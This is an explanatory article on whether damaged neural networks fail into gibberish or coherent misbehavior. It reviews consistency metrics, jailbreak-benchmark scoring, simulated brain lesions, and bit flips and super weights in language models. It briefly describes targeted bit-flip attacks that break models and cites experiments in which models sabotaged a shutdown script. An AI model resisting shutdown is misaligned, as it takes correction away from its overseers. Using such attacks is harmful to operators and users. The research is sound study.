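# Do damaged neural networks fail toward incoherence or toward coherent misbehavior?

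## What counts as damage, incoherence and coherent misbehavior

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Chatbots use one kind, the large language model, while image classifiers and game-playing agents use others. A network can be damaged when a memory chip flips a stored digit, an intruder alters the model's file, an engineer removes parts to make it cheaper to run, or an error occurs during training. Some damaged language models then print gibberish. Others still write clear and accurate prose but answer requests that they used to refuse, and in a few experiments a network has kept its skill but used it toward a different goal.

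The distinction matters in practice because a model that still writes well may do harm for some time before anyone notices a change, whereas anyone can see that a model printing gibberish has broken, and its operator can switch it off. Evidence on which failure to expect comes from psychologists who cut connections in simulated brains, engineers who study faulty chips, security researchers who tamper with stored models, and alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems behave as people intend. Some of their measures do not distinguish between the two failures, so the terms need to be defined before the results mean much.

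### Where damage strikes

A *weight* is a number that sets the strength of one connection in the network, and it normally stays fixed while people use the model. An *activation* is a number the network computes from its weights and the current input.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, divides the training that sets a network's weights into stages. In pretraining, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. Post-training then refines the result. Fine-tuning continues the training on a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning rewards desirable outputs and penalizes undesirable ones, often according to human preferences. *Safety training* is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave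 acceptably. Because it comes after the model has acquired its language and much of its knowledge, damage could conceivably remove the refusals and leave the rest.

The network uses a damaged weight for every later answer until someone loads a clean copy. A change to an activation affects only the computation in progress, although a researcher can repeat it at every step. In faulty arithmetic, the stored weights and the program are correct, but a chip returns a wrong product. Engineers call this *silent data corruption* when the hardware doesn't signal an error. All of these are *perturbations*, changes to weights, activations or arithmetic that training did not prepare the network for.

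Corrupted training also counts as damage, but it works differently. If a programming mistake rewards the wrong behavior, or someone plants bad examples in the data, the training algorithm still adjusts the weights together to fit the faulty signal. No individual weight in the resulting network is wrong in the way that a weight with a flipped bit is.

It also matters whether a person or an optimizing program selected the damage for its effect on behavior. Damage selected this way is *chosen damage*. *Random damage* occurs without regard to its effect on behavior, as when a memory cell wears out or noise is added to all weights alike. A researcher who deliberately sets a random tenth of the weights to zero still does random damage, while one who tries a thousand random changes and keeps the worst does chosen damage. Either kind can be as small as a single bit. But chosen damage draws on information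 about the network that random damage lacks, so proof that an attacker can make a model harmful with a few changes is not proof that a few accidental changes would do the same.

### Three ways to fail

*Incoherence* is output that serves no purpose, such as gibberish, endless repetition or errors that vary from trial to trial. In *lost restraint*, the model stays competent but no longer does something it was trained to do, such as refuse harmful requests. In *altered aim*, the model stays competent but its behavior consistently serves a different purpose. *Coherent misbehavior* covers both lost restraint and altered aim.

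Lost restraint and an altered aim are easy to confuse because either can lead a fluent model to produce harmful text. If a user asks for a threatening letter, a chatbot that has lost its restraint writes it because it still does what users ask, and the harmful purpose is the user's. The same chatbot gives a sound recipe when asked for soup. A chatbot with an altered aim might include a poisonous ingredient without being asked. Innocent requests therefore distinguish the two failures better than harmful ones do, at least when the new aim is broad enough to show up in ordinary conversation.

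A model may move from one category to another as the damage grows. It could lose a restraint under light damage and the ability to produce coherent language under heavy damage, so a study that tested only one level of damage would find only one of these failures.

### Measuring consistency

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, proposed a way to put a number on incoherence. They asked whether AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing goals that nobody intended or by taking actions that further no goal at all, and they borrowed a standard tool from statistics, the bias-variance decomposition. Ask a model the same question many times. Its *bias* is the distance between its average answer and the right one, and its *variance* is the scatter of the individual answers around that average. Then:

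error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Error-incoherence runs from 0, where the model never departs from its average behavior, to 1, where every error is inconsistent. Statisticians usually apply the decomposition to many copies of a model, each trained from scratch. Hägele and colleagues instead used one fixed model, with randomness coming from how it sampled words and, in some tests, from the worked examples in the prompt.

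Suppose a question has four options and A is correct, so the correct answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). A model that picks B every time has the average answer (0, 1, 0, 0). Its squared bias, the squared distance between its average answer and the correct one, is 1 + 1 = 2. Its variance is 0 because its answers never change. A model that guesses evenly has the average answer (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), so its squared bias is 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. Each guess is the same squared distance from the average, so the variance is also 0.75 and the error-incoherence is 0.5.

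| Behavior on the question | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Guesses evenly among the four | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Picks A three times in four, otherwise B | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Always prints a blank line | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The study's main figures use a logarithmic version of the decomposition, and the squared-error version gave similar trends. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all current in mid-2025. They answered science and general-knowledge questions, repaired software, and responded to questions about topics such as their own survival, generally with at least 30 samples per question. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models made less incoherent errors on easy questions, but their errors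 on the hardest questions tended to be more incoherent, though the trend was noisy. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number averaged and left the bias unchanged, so error-incoherence fell.

All of these models were undamaged, so the study is not evidence about what damage does, but it provides a useful baseline. Healthy models already make erratic errors, especially on long tasks, so an experimenter who finds erratic errors in a damaged model needs to know how many the model made before it was damaged.

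The measure has a serious limit for damaged models, because it can give a badly broken model the same score as one steadily pursuing a wrong goal. When a model in the study gave no readable answer, Hägele and colleagues scored the response as equal probability on every option. A model that printed a blank line for every input would therefore have a variance of exactly 0 and an error-incoherence of 0. Such a failure is plausible, since a single flipped bit can make one output dominate everything a network produces. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2026, made the same objection, and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, conceded the point about the broken model. A reply from the team also suggested that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name for what they measured.

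The score can also mislead about good models. In the table, the model that is right three times in four scores as more incoherent than the one that guesses. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, ran made-up answers through the study's released code. A model that is right 8 times in 9 scored 1.000, while a model that gives the same wrong answer 8 times in 9 scored 0.125. As a model improves, its consistent errors disappear and variance makes up a larger share of its remaining error, even if it changes its answers less often. Graham and colleagues argue that this alone could produce the reported trend with size. Four other measures of inconsistency, computed from the same data, were all lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of three families.

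Consistency across trials is therefore not enough to distinguish a broken model from a purposeful one. Judging a damaged network requires checking whether it is still fluent, whether it is still competent at tasks unrelated to the suspected failure, and whether its errors consistently serve the same goal.

### Fluency, competence and a common end

Fluency is the easiest to check. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. The experimenter records the probability the model gives to each successive word of a human-written passage, then averages those probabilities on a logarithmic scale. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 words. A very high value means the model has lost its language ability. A low value is less conclusive, because a model can predict other people's sentences tolerably and still get stuck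 in a loop when it writes its own, so the experimenter should also read samples of its output.

A fluent model may give bad answers simply because it has lost knowledge, so competence needs a separate test. The LessWrong critique objected on similar grounds that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a lack of propensity. A damaged model that recommends a dangerous dose of a drug may have acquired a harmful aim, or it may have forgotten some pharmacology. If its arithmetic and general knowledge have also declined, forgetting is the simpler explanation. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) quantifies the distinction by comparing an agent's performance with what full use of its abilities would allow. A score of 1 means that the agent fully uses its abilities, however limited they are, 0 matches random behavior, and a negative score is worse than random.

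Researchers usually measure restraint by the *harmful-compliance rate*, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers. Security papers often call it the attack success rate. The rate depends heavily on who or what judges whether the model has answered. The crudest method searches the response for stock refusal phrases, such as apologies or "I cannot", and counts everything else as compliance. Gibberish contains none of these phrases, so a model that damage has reduced to nonsense scores as fully compliant, which makes incoherence look like lost restraint.

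Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, measured the distortion by comparing automatic judges with five paid labelers on 1,361 responses to forbidden requests. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overstated the human ratings by 0.48 on average, while their own judge overstated them by 0.01. Their judge gives refusals a zero and scores other responses by averaging ratings of how specific and how convincing they are, so a response scores high only if the model was both willing and able to help. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a wider gap. One set of answers from three models scored 96.0% by refusal phrases and 2.7% by a judge that followed the scoring instructions of Souly and colleagues. When Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 50 of the final answers from one of those models, they found that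 31 only translated the request.

The number of attempts also affects the results. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2, an older open model, 50 harmful requests in their original wording. In the main test, none drew a harmful answer. After 100 tries at each request, the phrase search counted all 50 as successes and the stricter judge counted half, with incoherent and unrelated text among the outputs. If a model has a 1% chance of complying on each independent try, it has about a 60% chance of complying at least once in 90 tries. An experimenter who samples the damaged model more often than the intact one may therefore find a loss of restraint that the damage did not cause.

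Some responses open with a refusal and then help anyway. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) therefore treats refusal as an intermediate signal and separately scores how far a response legitimizes the harm and how far it enables it.

None of these rates can show that a model's aim has changed, because a model may give many harmful answers that are inconsistent with one another. Graham and colleagues tested for this with 175 questions on which a consistent agent should rarely contradict itself. They sampled each model 20 times per question and had another language model sort the answers into incompatible positions. Ordinary chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 positions per question. Most models fine-tuned on narrow sets of bad or slanted examples contradicted themselves much more. One, trained on harmless-looking facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography,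 often identified itself as Hitler, but was equally likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?". It scored 95% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 94% for the original model. The model was still fluent and competent, but its harmful answers did not describe one character with one purpose. The researchers acknowledge that their choice of questions rests on judgment, but the contradictions they print are hard to dismiss.

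The opposite mistake is to attribute a purpose to behavior that has a more mundane cause. Graham and colleagues cite experiments in which models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their work, which looked like self-preservation. The resistance largely disappeared once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority.

A stronger test starts by specifying a candidate goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes the usual approach as comparing an agent's actions with the best possible actions for that goal. The study then changes the agent's surroundings to see whether the goal-directed behavior persists. A damaged network passes this test only if a new goal fits its actions better than the old one does, and still fits them when the surroundings change.

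## Reading networks with simulated brain lesions

In the 1980s, psychologists and computer scientists known as connectionists modeled the mind as a network of simple units joined by weighted connections. Such a network stores each piece of knowledge across many connections and uses each connection for many pieces, so losing a few connections makes many answers slightly worse but rarely eliminates any one of them. This gradual decline is called *graceful degradation*, and the textbook *Connectionism and the Mind* (2002) lists it among the attractions of the approach. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, valued it because it gave them a range of states between perfect performance and total loss, which they could compare with the partial impairments of patients.

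Graceful degradation describes only how many answers go wrong. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski reported what the wrong answers looked like in a small network trained to turn 20 three-letter words into patterns of 30 features of meaning. When they removed single units from its middle layer, only 1.4% of the answers became wrong, but 59% of the wrong answers were the exact meaning of another word on the list. Thirty on-off features allow about a billion patterns, and only 20 of those matched words, so the network was very unlikely to produce another word's meaning by chance.

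### Mapping spelling to meaning

Hinton and Tim Shallice followed this up in *Lesioning an Attractor Network* (1991). They wanted to explain deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain injury. A patient may read RIVER aloud as "ocean". Nearly all such patients also make visual errors, such as "sandals" for SCANDAL, and mixed ones, such as "skirt" for SHIRT. Most earlier accounts explained this combination by assuming injuries at several places, and Hinton and Shallice asked whether an injury at one place could produce it.

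Their network learned 40 words of three or four letters, eight from each of five categories: indoor objects, animals, body parts, foods and outdoor objects. The words' spellings were unrelated to their meanings. Each of the 28 input units stood for one letter in one position. Each of the 68 output units stood for a feature of meaning, such as having legs or living on farms, and an average word switched on about 15 of them.

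Signals ran from the letter units through 40 intermediate units to the meaning units. The meaning units also exchanged signals with 60 "clean-up" units, which let combinations of features influence one another. The units updated seven times for each word, and training continued until every meaning unit came within 0.1 of its correct value.

The state of the 68 meaning units at any moment is a point in a 68-dimensional space, and each word's correct meaning is also a point in that space. As the units update, their state moves toward a known meaning and settles there. A point where nearby states settle is called an *attractor*, and the region of states that settle there is its *basin of attraction*.

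Hinton and Shallice then removed random units, removed random connections between two layers, or added noise to the weights. They repeated each lesion ten times and presented all 40 words each time. If the resulting pattern was close enough to one word's meaning, and clearly closer to it than to any other, they counted that word as the response. Otherwise they recorded an omission. For the input CAT, "cot" was a visual error because it shares a letter, "dog" a semantic error, "rat" a mixed error and "mug" an unrelated one.

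A network that picked wrong words blindly would produce some errors of every type. In the original study, visual, semantic and mixed errors all exceeded their chance rates at every lesion site except one, the connections from meaning units to clean-up units, where damage did least harm. Plaut and Shallice later rebuilt the network and reported how its errors divided:

| Damaged connections | Visual | Mixed | Semantic | Unrelated |
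|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to intermediate units | 30.3% | 36.5% | 24.6% | 8.5% |
| Intermediate units to meaning | 8.1% | 46.5% | 41.9% | 3.5% |
| Clean-up units to meaning | 6.1% | 61.2% | 32.7% | 0% |
| *Wrong words picked at random* | 29.9% | 6.2% | 11.8% | 52.2% |

In the first row, the damaged network made 3.6 visual errors for each unrelated error, compared with about 0.6 for random picking. This ratio is the fair comparison, although the visual errors look like chance on their own.

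These percentages are shares of a small number of wrong words. After losing 30% of the connections from letters to intermediate units, the rebuilt network read 38.1% of words correctly, gave a wrong word for 5.0%, and gave no answer for the rest, more than half. Omissions still carried information about the word's category. When Hinton and Shallice cut every connection from the meaning units to the clean-up units, 60% of trials ended in omission, but in 92% of those the pattern of activity was closer to the correct category than to any other, compared with 20% expected by chance.

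### How a wrong word comes out whole

CAT and COT differ by one letter, so they send similar signals into the network, but one is an animal and the other a bed. Networks have difficulty learning to give very different outputs for very similar inputs, so the trained network gets from letters to meaning in two steps. The letters produce a rough pattern that only has to fall somewhere inside the right basin, and interactions among the meaning units then move it to the exact meaning. The starting patterns for CAT and COT can therefore lie close together on either side of the boundary between their basins, even though their final meanings are far apart.

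Suppose meaning were a single number, with the attractor for CAT at 0, the attractor for COT at 10 and the boundary between their basins at 5. The letters C-A-T produce a starting value of 4, which slides down to 0. If damage to the clean-up connections moves the boundary to 3.5, the same starting value falls in the basin of COT and slides up to 10, so the network ends with the complete meaning of "cot". Damage nearer the letters can have the same result by shifting the starting value from 4 to 5.5 while the boundary stays at 5. Because related meanings lie near one another, a displaced pattern for CAT can also fall into the basin of DOG, which produces a semantic error.

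On this account, the undamaged part of the network makes the error well formed. Plaut and Shallice could check this by comparing networks. After early damage, a network with denser connections, and therefore stronger attractors, read 38.1% of words correctly and gave wrong words for 31.5%. A sparser network read 21.9% correctly and gave wrong words for 11.8%. The stronger attractors had produced both more correct words and more wrong ones. When the damage came after the last attractors, wrong words almost disappeared, because nothing remained to turn a damaged pattern into a word.

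The original experiment scored each response as either a known word or an omission, so it could not register a garbled blend of two words. Plaut and Shallice therefore added a second network that turned meanings into speech sounds, and accepted any well-formed string of sounds, including nonwords. The same mixture of errors appeared, which showed that the scoring rule had not produced the visual and semantic errors. The test was still biased against nonwords, because they had designed and trained the speech network to discourage blends. Damage to the speech network's own clean-up circuit left about half the words correct and very rarely produced a wrong word.

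### Other networks and other kinds of damage

Plaut and Shallice also tried five different layouts and a second learning procedure. With minor exceptions, visual, semantic and mixed errors occurred together wherever the network was damaged. Only some layouts, however, produced more mixed errors than the separate rates of visual and semantic errors would predict. More severe damage raised the share of unrelated errors. The pattern can also appear without a lesion. According to *Attractor dynamics in word recognition*, healthy people trying to recognize degraded words make both visual and semantic errors, and so does an intact attractor network when its input is degraded.

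The work had clear weaknesses as a theory of deep dyslexia. It represented a vocabulary with only forty words and a hand-made list of features, and patients generally give wrong words far more often than the networks did. Some patients also make semantic errors but few visual ones. Critics such as Alfonso Caramazza doubted that psychologists could learn how normal reading works by generalizing across patients. These criticisms do not affect the explanation of why the network fails as it does.

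A later critique, *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020), is more relevant to damaged networks in general. It identifies five methods of simulating damage in the literature: cutting connections, adding noise to weights, removing units, adding noise to activations, and shrinking all weights by a common factor. The choice of method seemed to matter in an influential model of memory for meanings, although many researchers had assumed it made no difference. Cutting connections impaired naming in general, while noise in the weights hurt the names of animals more than those of artifacts. Guest and colleagues tried to replicate this result twice and succeeded once. With an earlier version of the training items, cutting connections hurt artifacts more than animals, so the original contrast had depended on statistical properties of the training items.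 In a second model, which carried out routine sequences of actions, all the methods except shrinking the weights had equivalent effects.

### Language models compared with people with aphasia

A modern language model computes each word, or piece of a word, in one pass through a stack of layers, rather than settling into an attractor as Hinton and Shallice's network did. Researchers have nevertheless revived the comparison with patients, this time those with aphasia, the loss of language that often follows a stroke.

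In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) damaged LLaVA 1.6, an open model that answers questions about images. They used a standard clinical test in which people name 175 pictures, and kept the 158 that the intact model named correctly. Each lesion affected one of the model's 40 language layers. They randomly selected 10% to 100% of the layer's units and multiplied each of those units' weights by 1 + ε, where ε is random noise with a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2.0. Even the mildest noise reverses the sign of nearly a fifth of the affected weights. They tested each of 4,000 combinations of layer, proportion and noise 50 times.

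Accuracy fell from 96.5% under the lightest damage to 0.6% under the heaviest. The damaged model called peas "corn", a pen "Pencil" and a tractor "Ideas", and under heavy noise it called a tractor "sassd". When early layers were damaged, it mostly gave no usable answer. Semantic errors came mainly from damage to the middle and upper layers, and invented words from damage to the last ones. The model rarely answered with a wrong real word that sounds like the target. Such errors made up at most 8.4% of responses, in the most susceptible layer, compared with 38% in patients who mainly make this kind of error.

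For 97.8% of 278 people with aphasia, Yang and colleagues found a simulated lesion that reproduced the patient's count in at least six of seven response categories, within the variation expected when someone retakes the test. But they chose each patient's best match from 200,000 runs. When they drew only five lesions at random, the match rate fell to 34.9%, compared with 25.8% for artificial profiles that kept each category's frequencies but scrambled the links between categories. The model's errors occur together in patterns that resemble those of patients, but much of the 97.8% figure comes from the size of the search.

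Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) reached a more skeptical conclusion in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*. In five small models with about a billion weights each, they set a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the weights in one component to zero. Another language model scored 112,426 outputs and 6,000 texts from patients and healthy speakers for symptoms of aphasia. Every symptom they looked for appeared in the damaged models, but in different proportions than in the human texts. Repetition loops appeared in 43.4% of the models' outputs and 10.9% of the human texts, while unclear meaning appeared in 14.4% and 45.2%, respectively. In a subset that clinicians had scored, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classical syndrome, and none of the 255 model texts did.

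The test itself probably caused some of the looping, because the models always chose the most likely next word, which encourages repetition. The effects also depended on model size. In a larger model, with about 7 billion weights, removing a component from a single layer caused no detectable symptoms. Symptoms appeared only when the lesions covered several layers.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) presents these two studies as conflicting, but they tested different things. Yang and colleagues searched for a lesion to fit each patient and asked for one-word answers, which leave little room for a repetition loop. Roll and colleagues examined the typical effects of lesions, including on connected text. A few lesions can therefore make a model resemble a given patient even if most of the model's failures look nothing like aphasia.

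### Structure without an aim

The wrong words in these experiments are often well formed, and the errors are far from random, but they don't amount to an altered aim. When a network reads CAT as "dog", it is because the two meanings are close, and its errors on other words don't tend toward any common result. This is incoherence as defined earlier, even though each answer looks sensible on its own.

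One of Hinton and Shallice's lesions damaged the connections from the clean-up units to the meaning units. The network still read 75% of its food words, but no more than 34% in any other category. The same lesion had no such effect in a second copy of the network, trained from different random starting weights. An observer who saw only the first copy might have concluded that the network had some special provision for food.

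A damaged model can also produce fragments of its safety training that serve no safety purpose. Roll and colleagues quote a damaged model that was asked to describe a harmless scene. It describes a park, calls its own description good and the scene complex and nuanced, then apologizes and declines the request. A search for refusal phrases would count this output as a refusal, although there was nothing to refuse.

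*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) identified components linked to two types of aphasia and then disrupted them step by step. The decline was more systematic, and more like aphasia, than after random damage of the same size. It was more regular because the experimenters chose which components to damage, and the errors still served no goal of the model's own.

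## Models that collapse when one weight or bit is changed

In the lesioned reading networks, more damage generally meant more errors. But some modern language models with billions of weights stop producing language when a single weight changes, even though they tolerate changes to thousands of others. This is partly because of how computers store numbers.

### What one flipped bit does to a weight

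Many language models store their weights in *bfloat16*, a 16-bit format that works like scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, eight hold an exponent and seven hold a fraction:

weight = ± (1 + fraction ÷ 128) × 2^(exponent − 127)

The closest this format comes to 0.02 is 1.28125 × 2^−6, with a fraction of 36 and an exponent of 121. A *bit flip* turns one stored 0 into a 1, or the reverse, and its effect depends on which bit it hits:

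| Flipped bit | New value of a weight near 0.02 |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.0201 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.028 |
| Sign bit | −0.02 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.01 |
| Third-lowest exponent bit | 0.32 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | about 10^−21 |
| Highest exponent bit | about 7 × 10^36 |

The first flip changes the weight by about 0.6%. The last multiplies it by 2^128, because the highest exponent bit adds 128 to the exponent. The other 15 possible flips all leave the weight between −0.02 and 0.32. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) gives the general rule that a flip in the fraction has a bounded effect, while a flip in exponent bit *j*, counting from zero, multiplies or divides the weight by 2^(2^*j*).

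As with weights, the effect of a flip in an activation depends on which bit changes. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) covers flips in the activations that a language model keeps in memory from text it has already processed. After a flip in a fraction bit, a model that had offered "Hydrogen" or "Helium" as names for an atom offered "Hydrogen" or "Oxygen" instead, and the rest of the answer barely changed. A flip in the highest exponent bit produced repetitive text unrelated to the prompt.

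### How one huge value spreads

A layer computes each output by multiplying its inputs by weights and adding up the products. If one product is vastly larger than the others, the others no longer affect the total. In a language model, each layer then adds its outputs to a set of running totals that all later layers read, so the huge value remains in those totals.

Most language models also rescale this list before each layer uses it, which can spread the damage to the undamaged values. Suppose the list holds 4,096 activations of about 1, and a fault raises one of them to 10,000. Rescaling divides every entry by the list's root-mean-square size, which is now about 156. The faulty entry becomes 64, and each of the others shrinks to about 0.006. The next layer then receives nearly the same input whatever the user wrote, which is one way a damaged model can come to give every question the same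 answer. An activation near 10^36 can cause a worse failure, because its square is too large even for the common 32-bit format, and the calculation may return infinity or an error code.

Errors also spread from word to word. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) injected faults into three open language models during 13 kinds of task. A language model generates each word from the ones before it, so one corrupted word can cause errors in all the later ones. Some faults died out, however, because parts of the models corrected the errors that reached them.

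### From graceful to graceless degradation

Before 2019, most evidence suggested that networks were hard to break. In one experiment, random errors in 2,600 of an image classifier's 2.5 million weights reduced its accuracy by no more than 5%. Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, suspected that such averages hid rare cases of severe damage, so they flipped bits one at a time in 19 image classifiers. They tested every bit of the eight smallest models and a sample of bits from the larger ones.

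Hong and colleagues found that, depending on the model, between 40% and 99% of weights had at least one bit whose flip removed more than a tenth of the model's accuracy. Most models had at least one bit whose flip removed over 90% of their accuracy. The researchers called this "graceless degradation". The serious damage came from flips that made a weight vastly larger. When they capped activations in the AlexNet classifier, the share of vulnerable weights fell from 47% to 3%, which is good evidence that very large values caused the damage.

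The risk from a random fault is lower than these percentages, because a weight counted as vulnerable if flipping any one of its 32 bits could do the damage. For a model in which 42% of weights were vulnerable, Hong and colleagues conservatively estimated that flipping a random bit had a 1.3% chance of causing serious harm.

Random bit flips in language models can have equally uneven effects. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small model from 2022, in which about three in every 10,000 bits of the main weights were flipped at random. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most trials, but it rose above 100 in 26 of them and reached 6,442 in the worst. All the trials had the same error rate, so the difference came from which bits flipped.

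### Super weights

Setting a single weight to zero can break a language model. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this to Llama-7B, an open model from 2023. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211, its average score on seven tests fell from 70% to 35%, and it wrote gibberish. When they instead zeroed 7,000 other unusually large weights, the average score fell by less than one point. They called the critical weight a *super weight* and found between one and six in each model they listed.

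The healthy model uses the super weight to create an activation far larger than its neighbors. The activation stays the same size through all the later layers, whatever the prompt. An extreme activation can therefore be harmless, and training has fitted the rest of this network to this particular one. Zeroing the super weight shrinks the activation by 75%. When Yu and colleagues restored the activation but left the weight at zero, the model recovered about 42% of the accuracy it had lost, so the weight must also matter in other ways.

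One effect of the super weight is to lower the probability of very common words and punctuation marks. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. The damaged model's most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%. The damage spread the probability thinly over many words instead of moving it to another description of winter, so a filler word ranked first.

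In July 2026, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag repeated the experiment in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. Zeroing the published super weights broke all five models they tried. OLMo-1B's perplexity, for instance, rose from 13 to 47,951. In five other models, mostly newer ones, they zeroed weights selected only for their size and found no measurable effect. They concluded that the phenomenon is not universal. The second test supports only the narrower claim that a large weight isn't necessarily critical, because those five models may have super weights that a ranking by size doesn't identify.

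*Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025), a company researcher's report, gives better evidence that some models lack super weights. It covers mixture-of-experts models, which send each word through only a few of their many subnetworks, or "experts". Wesel looked for super weights as the original study had and zeroed the candidates. Of the four models, only Qwen3 lost the ability to write coherent text. Wesel suspects that most mixture-of-experts models spread their work too evenly for one weight to become indispensable, but did not test this by training models differently.

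When asked whether to drop out of college, the damaged Qwen3 wrote an ellipsis and the word "I" over and over. That sample came from an unusually high randomness setting, which would make any model less coherent. At ordinary settings, the damaged model often ended its reply without writing anything.

### Collapse from ordinary-looking changes

Flipping a weight's sign bit changes its sign but not its size. Hong and colleagues tested such flips only one at a time, and their image classifiers survived. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) identified sign flips that do much more damage. Two flips removed 99.8% of the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. Two flips in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a mixture-of-experts model that reasons before it answers, reduced its accuracy on a set of 50 mathematics problems from 78% to 0%. The model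 repeated "I'm going to help you with the solution" rather than making small arithmetic errors.

Random sign flips did far less damage. Many image classifiers showed no consistent loss after as many as 100,000. The language models were somewhat more sensitive, perhaps because their mistaken outputs are fed back in as input, but the same Qwen3 model still scored 70% after 27 random sign flips. A single random flip of the highest exponent bit, however, cut its score to 6%. For accidental damage, the kind of bit flipped can therefore matter as much as which weight it belongs to.

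In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) considered only bit flips that left the changed weight within the normal range for its layer. In each of seven language models with between 1.7 billion and 14 billion weights, they still found a single flip that reduced accuracy to 0% on 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The models had scored between 53% and 77% before the damage. These are the worst results from three searches per model, so they show what an attacker could achieve but provide little evidence about accidental flips.

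A score of zero is odd on a four-option test, where guessing earns 25%. A model that always picked one of the four options would need to identify the right answers and avoid them to score zero, which would look like coherent misbehavior. A simpler explanation is that the damaged models no longer answered with any of the four letters. Both would produce the same accuracy, so telling them apart requires reading the outputs.

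### What the broken models write

In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (November 2026), Wang, Larson and colleagues tested single-bit flips in three older language models, Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. They used five existing methods to choose bits likely to do damage. Each method chose 64 bits in each model, for a total of 960 tests. They flipped one bit at a time and restored the model before the next test. They first converted the affected weights to 8-bit integers, which have no exponent, so no flip could produce an extremely large weight.

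After each flip, the model answered 1,140 MMLU questions. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy and recorded the first word or symbol the model would have written in reply to each question. They then calculated *output-string dominance*, the share of questions that got the most common of these first outputs. A model that answers A, B, C and D equally often has a dominance of 25%, and one that always begins with a line break has a dominance of 100%.

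Even among bits nominated as dangerous, 747 of the 960 flips cost the model less than a tenth of its accuracy. The results for the most damaging method on Llama-2 show how much the verdict depends on the measure:

| Effect on Llama-2 | Flips, out of 64 |
|---|---|
| Perplexity rose from 8.4 to 1,000 or more | 61 |
| Accuracy fell by half or more | 1 |
| At least 90% of replies began with something other than A, B, C or D | 60 |
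| One string began more than half of the replies | 53 |

The other three rows show that the damaged Llama-2 could no longer use language, even though it kept half its accuracy. The undamaged model answered only 47% of the questions correctly, so guessing would preserve slightly more than half its accuracy. The test must also have compared only the probabilities of the four letters, because the damaged model began nine replies in ten with something else and could not otherwise have kept half its accuracy. Wesel noticed the same effect in the damaged Qwen3, which scored above chance when the test compared only the four letters but produced nonsense in conversation. In OLMo-7B, Subramanian and colleagues saw perplexity rise more than 4,000-fold while accuracy on an easy science test fell only from 73% to 61%.

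A line break dominated the output after 14 of the 53 flips in the last row, more than any other string. Blank text dominated after nine, and most of the remaining flips each had a different dominant string. Wang and colleagues then flipped bits at the same 64 positions in three models that answer questions about images and use Llama-2 as their language component. Those questions called for a word or short phrase, so the models had no list of letters to choose from. In these models, every flip reduced accuracy by at least half.

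Some damage was much harder to notice. With another selection method, 18 flips each caused one string to dominate Llama-2's replies, and for 16 of them the string was "A". At least 14 of the 18 reduced the model's accuracy by less than a tenth. An operator who tracked only accuracy would miss that the model was choosing the first option more than half the time. Checking only for a dominant string would also miss some damage. In Mistral-7B, at least 31 flips selected by this method halved the accuracy without making any one string dominant.

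A model that begins every reply with a line break would have an error-incoherence of 0, so someone would have to read its full replies to tell whether it was broken or purposeful. Wang and colleagues recorded only how each reply began, so it is unclear whether a model would have recovered a few words later. They also didn't send any harmful requests, so we don't know whether the models with milder damage would still have refused them.

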